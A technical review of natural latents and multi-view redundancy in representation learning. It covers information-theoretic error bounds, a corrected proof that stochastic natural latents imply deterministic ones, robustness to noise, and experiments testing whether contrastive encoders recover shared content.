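Two well-known papers on learning from views use the word "redundancy" for something else. Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models*, define it in relation to a label Y that someone later wants to predict. For each view they measure what is lost by using that view alone:

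εᵢ = E[ ( E[Y | Xᵢ] − E[Y | X₁, X₂] )² ].

The views are redundant in this sense if both errors are small. Both errors are 0 if each view determines the label Y, but they can also be 0 when neither view does. For example, if Y is a coin toss unrelated to either view, the best prediction is always one half, so both errors are 0. When both errors are exactly 0, each view determines the best prediction of Y. That prediction is a redund, and any mediator determines it.

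Their main lemma concerns a two-stage strategy that infers the second view from the first, then predicts the label from the inferred view. The mean squared gap between this prediction and the best prediction from both views is at most (√ε₁ + √ε₂)². If the errors ε₁ and ε₂ are both 0.01, the gap is at most 0.04.

Mediation has a separate role in their theory. Tosh and colleagues suppose that a hidden variable H makes the views independent, without requiring either view to reveal it. If H takes m values, the density ratio that contrastive training estimates is

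p(x₁, x₂) / p(x₁)p(x₂) = Σ P(h | x₁) P(h | x₂) / P(h),

where the sum runs over the values of H. This is an inner product of two vectors with m entries, so encoders with m outputs can represent it exactly. Since the pair of views is itself always a possible H, the result is useful only if some mediator has few values. The mediator limits the size of the representation, but it need not be unique.

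Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, use the phrase "redundancy reduction" for overlap between the components of one representation. The idea goes back to the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who proposed in 1961 that the senses recode their input into statistically independent parts. Their loss is

Σ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σ Cᵢⱼ²,

where Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between output i for one view and output j for the other, the right-hand sum runs over i ≠ j, and λ is a weight. The left-hand term rewards outputs that match across views, which is close to the redundancy that a natural latent needs. The right-hand term penalises different outputs for correlating with each other. Two outputs that both copy the mug's height satisfy the matching term perfectly but incur the largest possible penalty from the other.

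*Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) describes the penalty as applying to pairs of outputs, so it can miss dependence among three or more. For example, if two outputs are independent fair bits and a third records whether they differ, each pair is independent even though any two outputs determine the third.

Zbontar and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet photographs and fitted a linear classifier to its representations. The classifier's accuracy was 71.4% with the full loss, 57.3% with only the matching term, and 0.1% with only the decorrelation term, which is chance level for a thousand classes.

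## Whether the guarantees survive noise and approximation

A small increase in noise can destroy exact sharing. In the earlier vowel example, each view is a vowel's number, from 0 to 3, plus a private number between −0.4 and 0.4, and the common part holds 2 bits. If the private numbers instead range from −0.51 to 0.51, a view of 0.5 could come from vowel 0 or vowel 1, so a function of one view that always equals a function of the other must take the same value for both vowels. The same applies to vowels 1 and 2, and to 2 and 3. The common part is therefore a constant, and its entropy drops from 2 bits to 0, even though a single view leaves only about 0.03 bits of uncertainty about the vowel.

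Most real sensors overlap more than this. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) uses the example of two people watching one room through cameras in opposite corners, and notes that one per cent noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent. The theory can apply to photographs and recordings only if its guarantees still hold when the two conditions are nearly true.

### Errors measured in bits

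Wentworth and Lorell give each condition an error. For two views, the mediation error ε_med is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), as before, and a latent Λ′ is a redund to within ε_red if H(Λ′ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε_red for each view. The theorem that a mediator determines every redund then becomes

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

They prove this with diagrams, but three steps of information theory also give it.

1. Split the uncertainty into H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁, Λ). The last term is at most H(Λ′ | X₁), because knowing more cannot increase uncertainty on average.

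2. Adding X₂ to one side can only increase dependence, so I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | X₂, Λ).

3. Here I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) is the mediation error, and I(Λ′; X₁ | X₂, Λ) is at most H(Λ′ | X₂).

When the private numbers range from −0.51 to 0.51, the vowel is still an exact mediator, and it is a redund to within 0.03 bits. Any other exact mediator must therefore determine the vowel to within 0.06 bits.

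*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether low conditional entropy implies that some function gives the right value with high probability. It does for discrete latents, because a standard inequality limits the best guess's probability of error to at most half the conditional entropy in bits, which is 3% in this case.

Wentworth and Lorell's worked example involves a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. The median of the first batch is nearly a redund, since the second batch usually has the same median. Given the second batch, the remaining uncertainty about the first median is about 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins with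 a bias within about 0.03 of one half. The theorem therefore implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

That bound is nearly three times the true value, which a Gaussian approximation puts at about 0.041 bits. The bound can be tightened to 0.058 bits because the first batch determines its own median exactly, which makes one of the two redundancy errors zero. Wentworth and Lorell set this refinement as an exercise. The theorem does not require the median to be a natural latent, and it is not one, because two batches that are both mostly heads still depend strongly on each other through the bias.

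The proven bound also gets worse as the number of views grows. For 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two views rather than treating every roll as a view.

### Latents with extra randomness

Wentworth and Lorell began with a weaker form of redundancy, in which a latent may contain randomness that no view reveals. A latent is a stochastic natural latent to within ε if

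I(Λ; X₂ | X₁), I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) and I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) are all at most ε.

An observer who has seen one view learns almost nothing more about Λ from the other, but may still be uncertain about Λ. A deterministic natural latent meets the stronger conditions used above, which require H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) to be small.

A reader's comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gives an everyday example. Suppose that a mirror fogs and a person gets goose pimples over nearly the same range of temperatures. The temperature is a stochastic natural latent because it explains why the two go together, and someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin. The mirror does not show what the temperature is, only whether it lies in the fogging range, and that fact is a deterministic natural latent.

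The difference matters for translation because two people could each add private coin flips to the same useful latent, and then neither latent would be a function of the other. Wentworth and Lorell consider this the main weakness of an earlier paper of theirs, which used stochastic latents. But stochastic latents are easier to find in data, because one can search for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted a theorem that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one with comparable error also exists.

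If an exact stochastic natural latent exists, the possible pairs of views fall into separate blocks, and the views are independent within each block. Either view alone determines the block, so the block's label is a deterministic natural latent. Every stochastic natural latent consists of this label plus irrelevant noise.

### A failed proof and its replacement

The approximate case took much longer. Wentworth and Lorell published a proof in August 2025 that relied on a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). The lemma replaces a latent that nearly meets both redundancy conditions with a fresh draw from P(Λ | X₂). The new latent meets one condition exactly, because the draw depends only on X₂. According to the lemma, its error on the other condition is at most nine times the original error.

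The errors are all Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure in bits how badly one probability distribution approximates another. To prove the lemma, Wentworth and Lorell scaled every error down by replacing the latent with an uninformative constant most of the time. They then used an approximation to KL divergence that works when the two distributions are very close. In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake. Scaling down might turn probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.002 and 0.001, which differ by very little, but one is still double the other, and KL divergence depends on that ratio. They also found counterexamples to the lemma itself, including a family in which the new error can be any number of times larger than the old one.

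Lorell (2025) soon proved a version of the lemma for Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is easier to work with because its square root is a metric. But the divergence never exceeds 1 bit, however different two distributions are, so a small value does not yield the entropy bounds above.

The counterexamples refuted the lemma but not the theorem it was meant to support. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Gillen and Harwood searched for views where the best deterministic latent is much worse than the best stochastic one. With two-valued views, the largest ratio of total errors they found was about 1.82, and a search over three-valued views found no larger ratio.

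They also noted that a constant latent has a total error of I(X₁; X₂), while a copy of one view has a total error equal to that view's conditional entropy given the other. The best deterministic latent therefore has a total error no larger than the smallest of I(X₁; X₂), H(X₁ | X₂) and H(X₂ | X₁). They hoped to show that stochastic latents cannot do much better than this bound, but a reader pointed out that they sometimes can. If two strings of 2k random bits agree on their first k bits and are otherwise independent, all three quantities equal k bits, but the shared half is an exact natural latent.

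Lorell completed a new proof in August 2026 after about a month of work with language models, and the Lean proof checker has verified it. For any two views with finitely many values, and any latent Λ, there is a deterministic function Γ of the views such that

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C × (the sum of Λ's three stochastic errors).

The constant C is the same for all distributions. It was 1,771 in Lorell's proof. Later contributors reduced it to 96 and showed that it cannot be below about 1.95. Another Lean proof extends the result to any number of views, with a constant that depends on how many views there are.

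The theorem has been proven, but the proven constant, C = 96, is too large for most practical uses. A constant latent achieves a total error of I(X₁; X₂), so the theorem adds something only if the stochastic latent's errors sum to less than about 1% of the mutual information. If the best constant is close to 2, as the searches suggest, the theorem would be informative for much noisier data. The proof also bounds only the total error. In some examples, a deterministic latent can keep the mediation error as low as the stochastic latent's only by increasing the redundancy errors by an arbitrarily large factor.

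### Agents who disagree slightly

All of these bounds assume that both agents have the same distribution over the views. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows how badly translation can fail without this assumption. In its example, Alice and Bob watch a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice believes the output almost always equals the input, and Bob believes it is almost always unrelated noise. Each assigns the other's theory a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰.

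The input is a natural latent for Alice, and a constant is a natural latent for Bob, each with errors of about a billionth of a bit (a million bits multiplied by 2⁻⁵⁰). The KL divergence between the two agents' distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, yet their natural latents differ by a million bits. So no bound can guarantee that agents with a small KL divergence have nearly equivalent natural latents.

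How much this matters is debatable. Some readers replied that a little evidence should sometimes change one's concepts completely, as when a decisive experiment settles a dispute between two theories. Two networks trained on slightly different photographs probably do not differ the way Alice and Bob do, though nobody has shown that a realistic difference in training data is harmless.

Wentworth and Lorell's partial remedy is to build each agent's latent by resampling every view from its distribution given the others. In the example, the agents' latents still differ by about a million bits, but what a given latent value implies about the views differs by only about 100 bits on average. They later proved a general bound for latents built this way, but it grows with the number of views.

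They also proved that if a latent is approximately natural over a mixture of distributions, and small changes in the mixing weights do not alter its errors, then it is approximately natural over each distribution in the mixture. The redundancy error for each distribution is at most the mixture's redundancy error divided by that distribution's weight. A weight of 10% therefore gives a bound of 10 times the mixture's error, and a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ gives a bound too large to be useful.

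### Sensor noise and the identifiability theorems

If each sensor adds its own independent noise to its view, the views remain independent given the shared factor g, so mediation survives. Exact redundancy generally fails, because a noisy view no longer determines g.

The theorems of Lyu et al. and of Karakasis and Sidiropoulos, like the content theorems, require each view to determine what is shared, so they do not apply when a view fails to do so. Han et al. and Gresele et al. allow noise, but only before an invertible function produces the view. Their results do not cover noise that enters afterwards, in the pixels.

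Noise can also leave the value of a latent undetermined even when the model is identified, whereas in the exact theorems identifying the model and recovering the latent's value coincide. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) examines this in the common factor model, where each measurement is a linear function of shared factors plus its own noise. The factors' values remain indeterminate even when the number of factors is known and the rotation is fixed.

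The effect can be large. Suppose a mug's height varies with a standard deviation of 10 mm, and two views measure it with independent Gaussian errors of the same size. The height equals the best estimate from both views plus a leftover error. Reversing the sign of that error gives another latent with exactly the same joint distribution with the views. Both latents are exact mediators and no data could distinguish them, yet their correlation is only 1/3. If each view instead averages 100 such measurements, the correlation rises to 0.99.

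Noise sometimes improves recovery, even though it violates the assumptions of an exact theorem. Without overlap between the vowels, maximising correlation could not distinguish a code for all four vowels from a coarse code that merged them into two pairs. With private numbers between −0.51 and 0.51, the vowels overlap, and the four-valued code has a correlation of about 0.994, compared with about 0.990 for the coarse code, if each encoder outputs the average of the two possible codes where vowels overlap. The coarse code has the lower correlation because it makes one large jump between neighbouring vowels instead of three smaller ones, and large jumps reduce the correlation more when a view is ambiguous.

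### A Gaussian latent at a chosen resolution

Conditional entropy is a poor measure of error for continuous latents. If the height varies by 10 mm as before, but each measurement has an error of only 1 mm, then after one measurement the height to the nearest millimetre still has about 2.1 bits of uncertainty. To the nearest tenth of a millimetre it has about 5.4 bits, and each further decimal place adds about 3.3 more. The exact height has infinitely many decimal places, so its redundancy error is infinite, which makes the bound ε_med + 2ε_red infinite and therefore useless. Differential entropy is finite, but it depends on the units and can be negative.

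One has to choose how much detail to keep, as engineers do in lossy compression. *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network* (De Andrade, Harell and Bajić, 2026) relaxes the notion of shared information in a similar way. Its codec has one channel for what different vision tasks have in common and separate channels for what is specific to each task.

In the mug example, the latent is the height to the nearest millimetre, and each view is a group of n independent measurements. After one group is observed, the standard deviation of the height is 1/√(n + 0.01) mm, so 100 times as many measurements make it about ten times smaller.

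| Measurements per view | Remaining standard deviation | Bits shared by the views | Redundancy error, each view (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 mm | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.10 mm | 6.1 | 0.26 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 mm | 9.5 | 0.026 | 4.1 |

Grouping makes the rounded height a better redund. It also makes it a worse mediator, because precise views share information about fractions of a millimetre that rounding discards. Finer rounding would reduce the mediation error but increase the redundancy errors. Once the measurements are precise, the sum of the three errors is lowest, at about 1.5 bits, when the rounding interval is about six times the remaining standard deviation. More measurements do not reduce this minimum.

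The stochastic definition avoids the infinity but not this floor. The exact height is a perfect mediator, but each of its stochastic redundancy errors is about half a bit, because a second view of equal precision halves the remaining variance. This adds ½ log₂ 2 bits of information about the height, however precise the views are. The error is also about half a bit for the bias of Carol's coin, and about 2.5 bits for a six-sided die, which has five free probabilities. Wentworth and Lorell can therefore reasonably describe a die's bias as an approximate natural latent over two large batches only if the error is judged relative to the information the batches share, which keeps growing with the number of rolls.

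The argument about good predictors relies on weaker conditions than those that define a natural latent. For example, with 10,000 measurements per view, the height rounded to whole millimetres is a poor mediator, but any exact mediator must still determine it to within about 0.05 bits.

It is less clear what replaces the common part, the redund that determines all others. In *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell offered a reward for settling whether an approximate version always exists, and the question still appears to be open. One difficulty is that combining good redunds can produce a worse one, as the mug example shows. With 10,000 measurements per view, one can round the height to whole millimetres from ten starting points a tenth of a millimetre apart. Each rounding has a redundancy error of 0.026 bits, but together they give the height to a tenth of a millimetre,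 with an error of 0.26 bits.

### Which guarantees degrade smoothly

The bound for predictors carries over directly to trained encoders. The mediation error of a representation g(X₁) equals the information it loses about the other view, so for any approximate redund Λ′,

H(Λ′ | g(X₁)) ≤ information loss + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

If an encoder of 10,000 measurements loses 0.1 bits of predictive information, it misses at most about 0.15 bits of information about the height in whole millimetres. This guarantee weakens in proportion to the errors. It requires no assumption about how the views arise, but the latent must be discrete, or continuous and measured at a chosen resolution.

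The theorems based on exact agreement have no comparable version. Their proofs exclude style only when alignment is perfect, and do not limit how much style an encoder may contain when alignment is nearly perfect. Suppose an encoder outputs the mug's height in whole millimetres plus one thousandth of its brightness, where brightness ranges from 0 to 1. The squared distance between matching codes is then at most one millionth, yet the code reveals the brightness exactly. Noise in the code would hide such a small signal, but the theorems assume noiseless codes. The finite-sample bound of Lyu and colleagues limits the influence of private factors, but it measures that influence by derivatives rather than in bits, and it assumes noiseless views.

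The InfoNCE theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues allows the latents to differ between views, but it does not bound the distortion when the learned distribution only approximately matches the true one.

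## Whether trained encoders recover content in controlled experiments

No trained encoder reaches perfect alignment, so researchers need experiments to measure how much style enters the representation in practice. They generate data from known latents, train an encoder on the observations alone, and then fit a readout that predicts each latent from the representation. They usually score the readout by R², where 1 means perfect prediction.

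### Five content variables and five style variables

In 2021, von Kügelgen and colleagues drew five content and five style variables from Gaussian distributions and passed all ten through a random invertible network. For the second view, they added Gaussian noise to each style variable, either always or with probability 0.75. They trained an encoder with five outputs using InfoNCE, with squared distance as the similarity and about 6,000 negatives. The readout could fit nonlinear functions.

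| Chance that a style variable changes | Correlations within each block | Style depends on content | R², content | R², style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | No | No | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | Yes | No | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | Yes | Yes | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The encoder recovered the content in every setting, and a linear readout did nearly as well. The style score of 0.80 can be consistent with the theorem, because a code that held only content would score about 0.8 on style in that setting. Each style variable there was a weighted sum of the content variables plus noise. With the distributions that von Kügelgen and colleagues used, the variance of the weighted sum averages 25 and that of the noise averages 5, so content accounts for roughly 83% of the variation in style.

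The score of 0.37 needs a different explanation, because content and style were independent in that setting and a code that held only content would score 0. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute the score to spare capacity. Correlated content variables have fewer effective dimensions, so three outputs captured nearly all of the content and the encoder used the rest for style. An encoder at the population optimum would not encode style, since five correlated variables still fill five dimensions. The trained encoder therefore departed from the theorem's solution here, and it may also have done so in the last setting, where the dependence of style on content would hide it.

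They also varied the number of outputs. With a single output, R² for content was only about 0.2 when the variables were independent and 0.4 when they were correlated. With more than five outputs, the encoder encoded style in the extra ones, as the theory predicts. Karakasis and Saad cite a result by Shrestha and Fu that requiring sparse representations makes content identifiable even when its dimension is unknown. That result applies to unpaired data from several domains.

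### Shortcuts in rendered scenes

For a harder test, von Kügelgen and colleagues built Causal3DIdent, a dataset of rendered images of seven kinds of object, including a hare, a cow and a teapot. Besides the kind of object, ten latents describe the object's position, rotation and hue, the background's hue, and the spotlight's position and hue. The encoder was a ResNet-18, a standard image network, with eight outputs.

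They made pairs either by ordinary augmentation or by changing chosen latents directly and taking the already rendered image whose latents were closest to the new values. The table gives classification accuracy for the object's class, where chance is 0.14, and R² for the other latents.

| How the pairs differ | Class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
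| Hues changed directly | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Positions changed directly | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Positions and hues changed directly | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.74 |

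None of these changes is meant to alter the object's class, so class should count as content in every row. The encoder always preserved class under direct changes, but not under colour distortion or cropping alone. Von Kügelgen and colleagues infer that it took shortcuts. A large crop keeps at least 80% of the image and does not change its colours, so the encoder can find the matching image from the background and object hues alone. With small crops, which can keep as little as 8% of the image, the readouts could recover only the background hue. Colour distortion removes this shortcut but adds colour factors that can serve as a new one. Combining the two augmentations removed enough shortcuts to make class useful for matching images.

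Under the combined augmentations, the encoder scored 0.74 on rotation, which suggests that it recorded much of the rotation itself as well as the class, although von Kügelgen and colleagues describe class as the only content variable. The typical rotation in these scenes depends on the class, so a code that recorded only the class would still score about 0.28, based on the distributions they give and assuming equally common classes.

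The same calculation shows that the encoder lost most of the rotation when only the hues changed, despite its perfect class scores. Rotation was content in that case, so under the theorem the code should have held all of it, but the encoder scored 0.30 on it, hardly more than the class alone would give. A 100-dimensional layer just before the output still gave an R² of about 0.7 for rotation. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that with a limited number of negatives, some content becomes redundant for finding the partner. The experimental design may also have contributed, because the partner was the nearest available image and the latents that were supposed to stay fixed therefore matched only approximately.

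Changing the number of outputs between 4 and 12 made little difference to most scores under the combined augmentations. Training with Barlow Twins gave mostly similar patterns, as did a set of real photographs of objects on a robotic arm, although even a supervised network struggled to predict the objects' shape in those photographs.

### Latents that change by different amounts

Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, argued that both main families of theorems misdescribe augmentation. The sphere theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues has every latent vary equally, while the content theorems hold some latents exactly fixed. A strong crop may keep only a few pixels, which can change an object's apparent position drastically. Blurring changes its sharpness moderately, and most augmentations barely affect its class. Rusak and colleagues therefore gave each latent its own concentration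 Λᵢ:

p(z̃ | z) ∝ exp( −Σᵢ Λᵢ (z̃ᵢ − zᵢ)² ), with z and z̃ on a sphere.

A large concentration Λᵢ means latent i hardly changes between the paired views x and x̃. Rusak and colleagues' loss, AnInfoNCE, replaces the usual similarity with −Σᵢ Λ̂ᵢ (gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x̃))² and learns the weights Λ̂ᵢ along with the encoder. As in the sphere theorem, the best similarity must match the log density ratio of the pairs. An encoder that keeps every latent at its true scale can match this ratio with learned weights, but not with ordinary InfoNCE, which weights all outputs equally. Rusak and colleagues prove that the optimum of AnInfoNCE recovers the latents up to rotations among those with equal concentration.

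One experiment used images from a generator trained on handwritten digits, with ten latents whose concentrations ranged from 5 to 50. AnInfoNCE recovered the latents with an R² of 99.7%, compared with 77.4% for InfoNCE.

The true latents of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs are unknown, so the experiments instead tested whether a linear readout could detect from the representation each of five colour changes to an image, such as a shift in brightness. Chance accuracy was 50%. The table also gives the accuracy of a linear readout for the object's class. Both readouts used the layer that practitioners normally keep.

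| Dataset and loss | Colour changes detected | Object class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, InfoNCE | 57.7% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10, AnInfoNCE | 80.5% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet, InfoNCE | 74.4% | 68.2% |
| ImageNet, AnInfoNCE | 79.3% | 59.0% |

AnInfoNCE recovered more of what augmentation changes but lowered accuracy. To find out why, Rusak and colleagues returned to Causal3DIdent. With augmented pairs, AnInfoNCE raised the nonlinear R² for the latents from 0.51 to 0.65, while class accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.84. With pairs generated directly from the latents, it raised R² from 0.24 to 0.94 and class accuracy stayed at 1.00. They conclude that augmentations are the main cause of the trade-off. In augmented digits, they found that the partners' latents did not follow the assumed distribution and sometimes formed two separate clusters.

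### A physical system with known causes

Later tests used physical measurements, captions and signals that vary between views. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a light tunnel in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*. The tunnel is a box with a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several sensors. The latents are the five settings the experimenters control: the brightness of the red, green and blue light, and the angles of the two filters.

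A test of the multi-view method of Yao and colleagues used 60,000 observations. Pairing camera images with light-sensor readings recovered the three colours, even though different colour settings can produce similar readings, which violates the theorem's assumptions. When images were paired with readings from an angle sensor, the image encoder failed to capture the angle, although this case should have been easier because the sensor measures the angle almost directly.

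A supervised network with the same architecture could predict the angles from the images, so the images do contain them. The method did no better on noiseless simulated data, which suggests that noise was not the main problem. Gamella and colleagues could not rule out the architecture or the limited sample as causes. Their result fits the sceptics' view that a theorem about optimal encoders may not describe the encoders that training produces. *The Loss Is Not Enough* also found this for latents on a sphere.

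### Captions that leave things out

*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) tests pictures with deliberately imperfect captions, some of which omit a factor such as size, while others sometimes give the wrong value. The theory predicts that the encoders will keep only the factors that the captions always describe correctly. Under the theory, the code need only determine this content locally, so distant values may share a code. This weaker claim avoids the gap in the earlier proofs for multidimensional content.

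In simulations with ten independent shared factors, R² was close to 1 for factors that the captions described and close to 0 for those they omitted. When the factors depended on one another, some omitted factors became partly predictable, as style did in the 2021 experiment. MPI3D-Complex, a dataset of real photographs, allowed a cleaner test because its factors are independent by design. Readouts predicted colour, shape and size well when the captions described them reliably, and poorly otherwise. These factors take discrete values, which the theorem does not cover.

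The paper also examines two much larger encoders, OpenCLIP models trained on the 400 million image–caption pairs of LAION-400M. On average, about 2.2% of captions mentioned a given colour, but only about 0.01% mentioned a given kind of image post-processing. Both models classified images better for frequently mentioned groups of concepts, such as animals and objects, than for rarely mentioned ones, such as emotions. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it. Emotions may be harder to see, some concepts might be rarely mentioned only because they rarely appear, and the true latents of these photographs are unknown.

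*LatentVerse* (2026) uses a simpler multimodal simulation to test a method that splits representations into shared and private parts. Labels defined by shared factors were easiest to predict from the shared part, and labels specific to one modality were easiest to predict from that modality's private part.

### Signals that only partly match

The content theorems require content to match exactly between views. Mikulasch and Zenke (*Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance*, 2026) instead let the shared signal drift. They prove that training can recover it up to an affine map if the code keeps all the predictive information and the code's distribution matches a suitable model, such as a Gaussian one.

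In their version of Causal3DIdent, one group of latents, the signal, had a correlation of about 0.9 between the two images, and the rest were random. The signal was either the object's position, rotation and hue, or the lighting and background. When training used their preferred method of keeping the codes spread out, a linear readout predicted every signal factor with an R² of at least 0.92. Other methods sometimes recovered a factor poorly, with R² as low as 0.24 for one rotation angle. The encoders had ten outputs, more than the signal needed, and some kept irrelevant information. When the signal was the lighting and background, R² was still 0.64 for one coordinate of the object's position with the preferred method.

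Mikulasch and Zenke assume that, given the signal in an image, the irrelevant factors in that image carry no information about the other view. This makes the signal an exact mediator, but not a redund, because the other view predicts it only imperfectly. As with latents on a sphere, an encoder can therefore recover the signal almost perfectly even though no exact natural latent exists.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study a method that pulls matching codes together while forcing the codes to follow a standard Gaussian distribution. If the latents are also standard Gaussian, with correlation ρ between views, the best encoder recovers them up to a rotation. Unlike the InfoNCE theorem, theirs comes with an error bound. Suppose the alignment loss is within δ of its minimum and the covariance of the codes is within ε of the ideal. After the best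 rotation, the mean squared error, summed over all latents, is then at most

D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

Klindt and colleagues tested their theory on simulations with up to 4,096 latents, on robotic control from pixels and on natural photographs. For ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0, the bound is about 0.06, but it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1, the case of exact redundancy. If the latents match exactly, every encoder that depends only on them aligns perfectly, so a linear code aligns no better than a distorted one.

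### What prediction scores leave out

All of these scores measure how well a readout can predict a latent from a representation. They test reasonably well whether the representation contains the latent, but less well whether it excludes everything else, since a low score may only mean that the readout could not decode what was there. Mikulasch and Zenke found that nonlinear readouts detected more irrelevant information than linear ones. Even an R² of 0.99 guarantees only about 3.3 bits of information about a Gaussian latent.

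A high R² from each view separately is evidence of approximate redundancy, at least at a coarse resolution. None of these experiments measured mediation error. Content did not mediate between the views in the 2021 simulations or under the direct changes in Causal3DIdent, which drew each new value from a distribution centred on the old one. The high content scores therefore came from data in which the content was not an exact natural latent.

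### A test of both conditions

A test of mediation and redundancy could use pairs of rendered images of mugs, with 16 equally likely heights and 256 equally likely brightness levels. Both images in a pair would show the same height. In one version of the data, the two brightness levels would be independent, which makes height an exact natural latent. In the other version, half the time the program would reuse the first image's brightness for the second, and otherwise it would draw a new level, so no exact natural latent would exist.

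After training an encoder, the researchers would round its code for the first photograph to a finite set of values, R. Rounding is necessary because a continuous code can have infinite entropy. They would then train a classifier to predict R from the second photograph, X₂, and measure its average cross-entropy K, in bits, on new pairs. Cross-entropy is never lower than the true uncertainty, so

H(R | X₂) ≤ K.

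This bounds the redundancy error, since the first photograph determines R exactly. The same classifier also bounds the mediation error. Because R is a function of X₁, its mediation error is I(X₁; X₂) − I(R; X₂), and I(R; X₂) is at least H(R) − K. Hence

I(X₁; X₂ | R) ≤ I(X₁; X₂) − H(R) + K.

The researchers can calculate I(X₁; X₂) from the program that generated the data, provided each photograph determines its height and brightness. They can estimate H(R) from how often each code occurs. The table gives the errors for two ideal encoders, assuming a perfect classifier.

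| Brightness in the second photograph | Code contains | R² for height | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn | Height | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Redrawn | Height and brightness | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Copied half the time | Height | 1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Copied half the time | Height and brightness | 1 | 5.0 | 0 |

The usual content score is perfect in all four cases, but only one of the codes is a natural latent. A readout for brightness would distinguish the two codes, but it would not show whether the photographs remain dependent given a code that contains only height.

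A weak classifier would inflate both bounds, so the researchers should first check that it predicts the true height from a photograph almost perfectly. They should also repeat the measurement at several rounding resolutions, because coarse rounding can hide a weak dependence of the code on brightness.

For natural photographs, I(X₁; X₂) is unknown, so this method can bound only the redundancy error. Researchers could still look for failures of mediation by training two models to identify the true partner X₂ among a set of candidates, one using only R and the other using all of X₁. If the model using all of X₁ does better on new pairs, and further training of the R-only model does not close the gap, then R probably leaves some dependence unexplained. Finding no gap would be weaker evidence that mediation holds, since both models might have failed to learn the same dependence.

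## Whether agreement between separately trained networks is evidence for natural latents

Nobody knows the true latents behind the text and photographs that large networks learn from, so Wentworth and Lorell instead use similarities between separately trained networks as evidence for natural latents. They cite the success of grafting and merging, in which researchers join parts of different networks or combine their weights. They also cite Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), who argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text.

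### Which neighbours two networks share

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the k = 10 nearest images in the vision model's representation and the 10 captions nearest to its caption in the language model's. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the fraction of those images whose captions are also in the second list, averaged over all images. Unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on n pairs, or about 0.01 here. Scores tended to be higher for language models that were better at predicting text.

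*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) recounts three proposed explanations for why separately trained networks converge on similar representations. Larger models can represent more functions, so different architectures have more functions in common. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a single task. Training favours simple solutions. All three are pressures on the learner, and they could make networks converge on a representation that is not a natural latent.

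Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons larger networks can appear more alike than they are. The first concerns centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities that two networks assign to all pairs of inputs. For unrelated representations made of independent Gaussian numbers, linear CKA is about d/(n + d), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of inputs, so it is about 0.5 when d equals n. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which gives deeper networks more chances to score highly.

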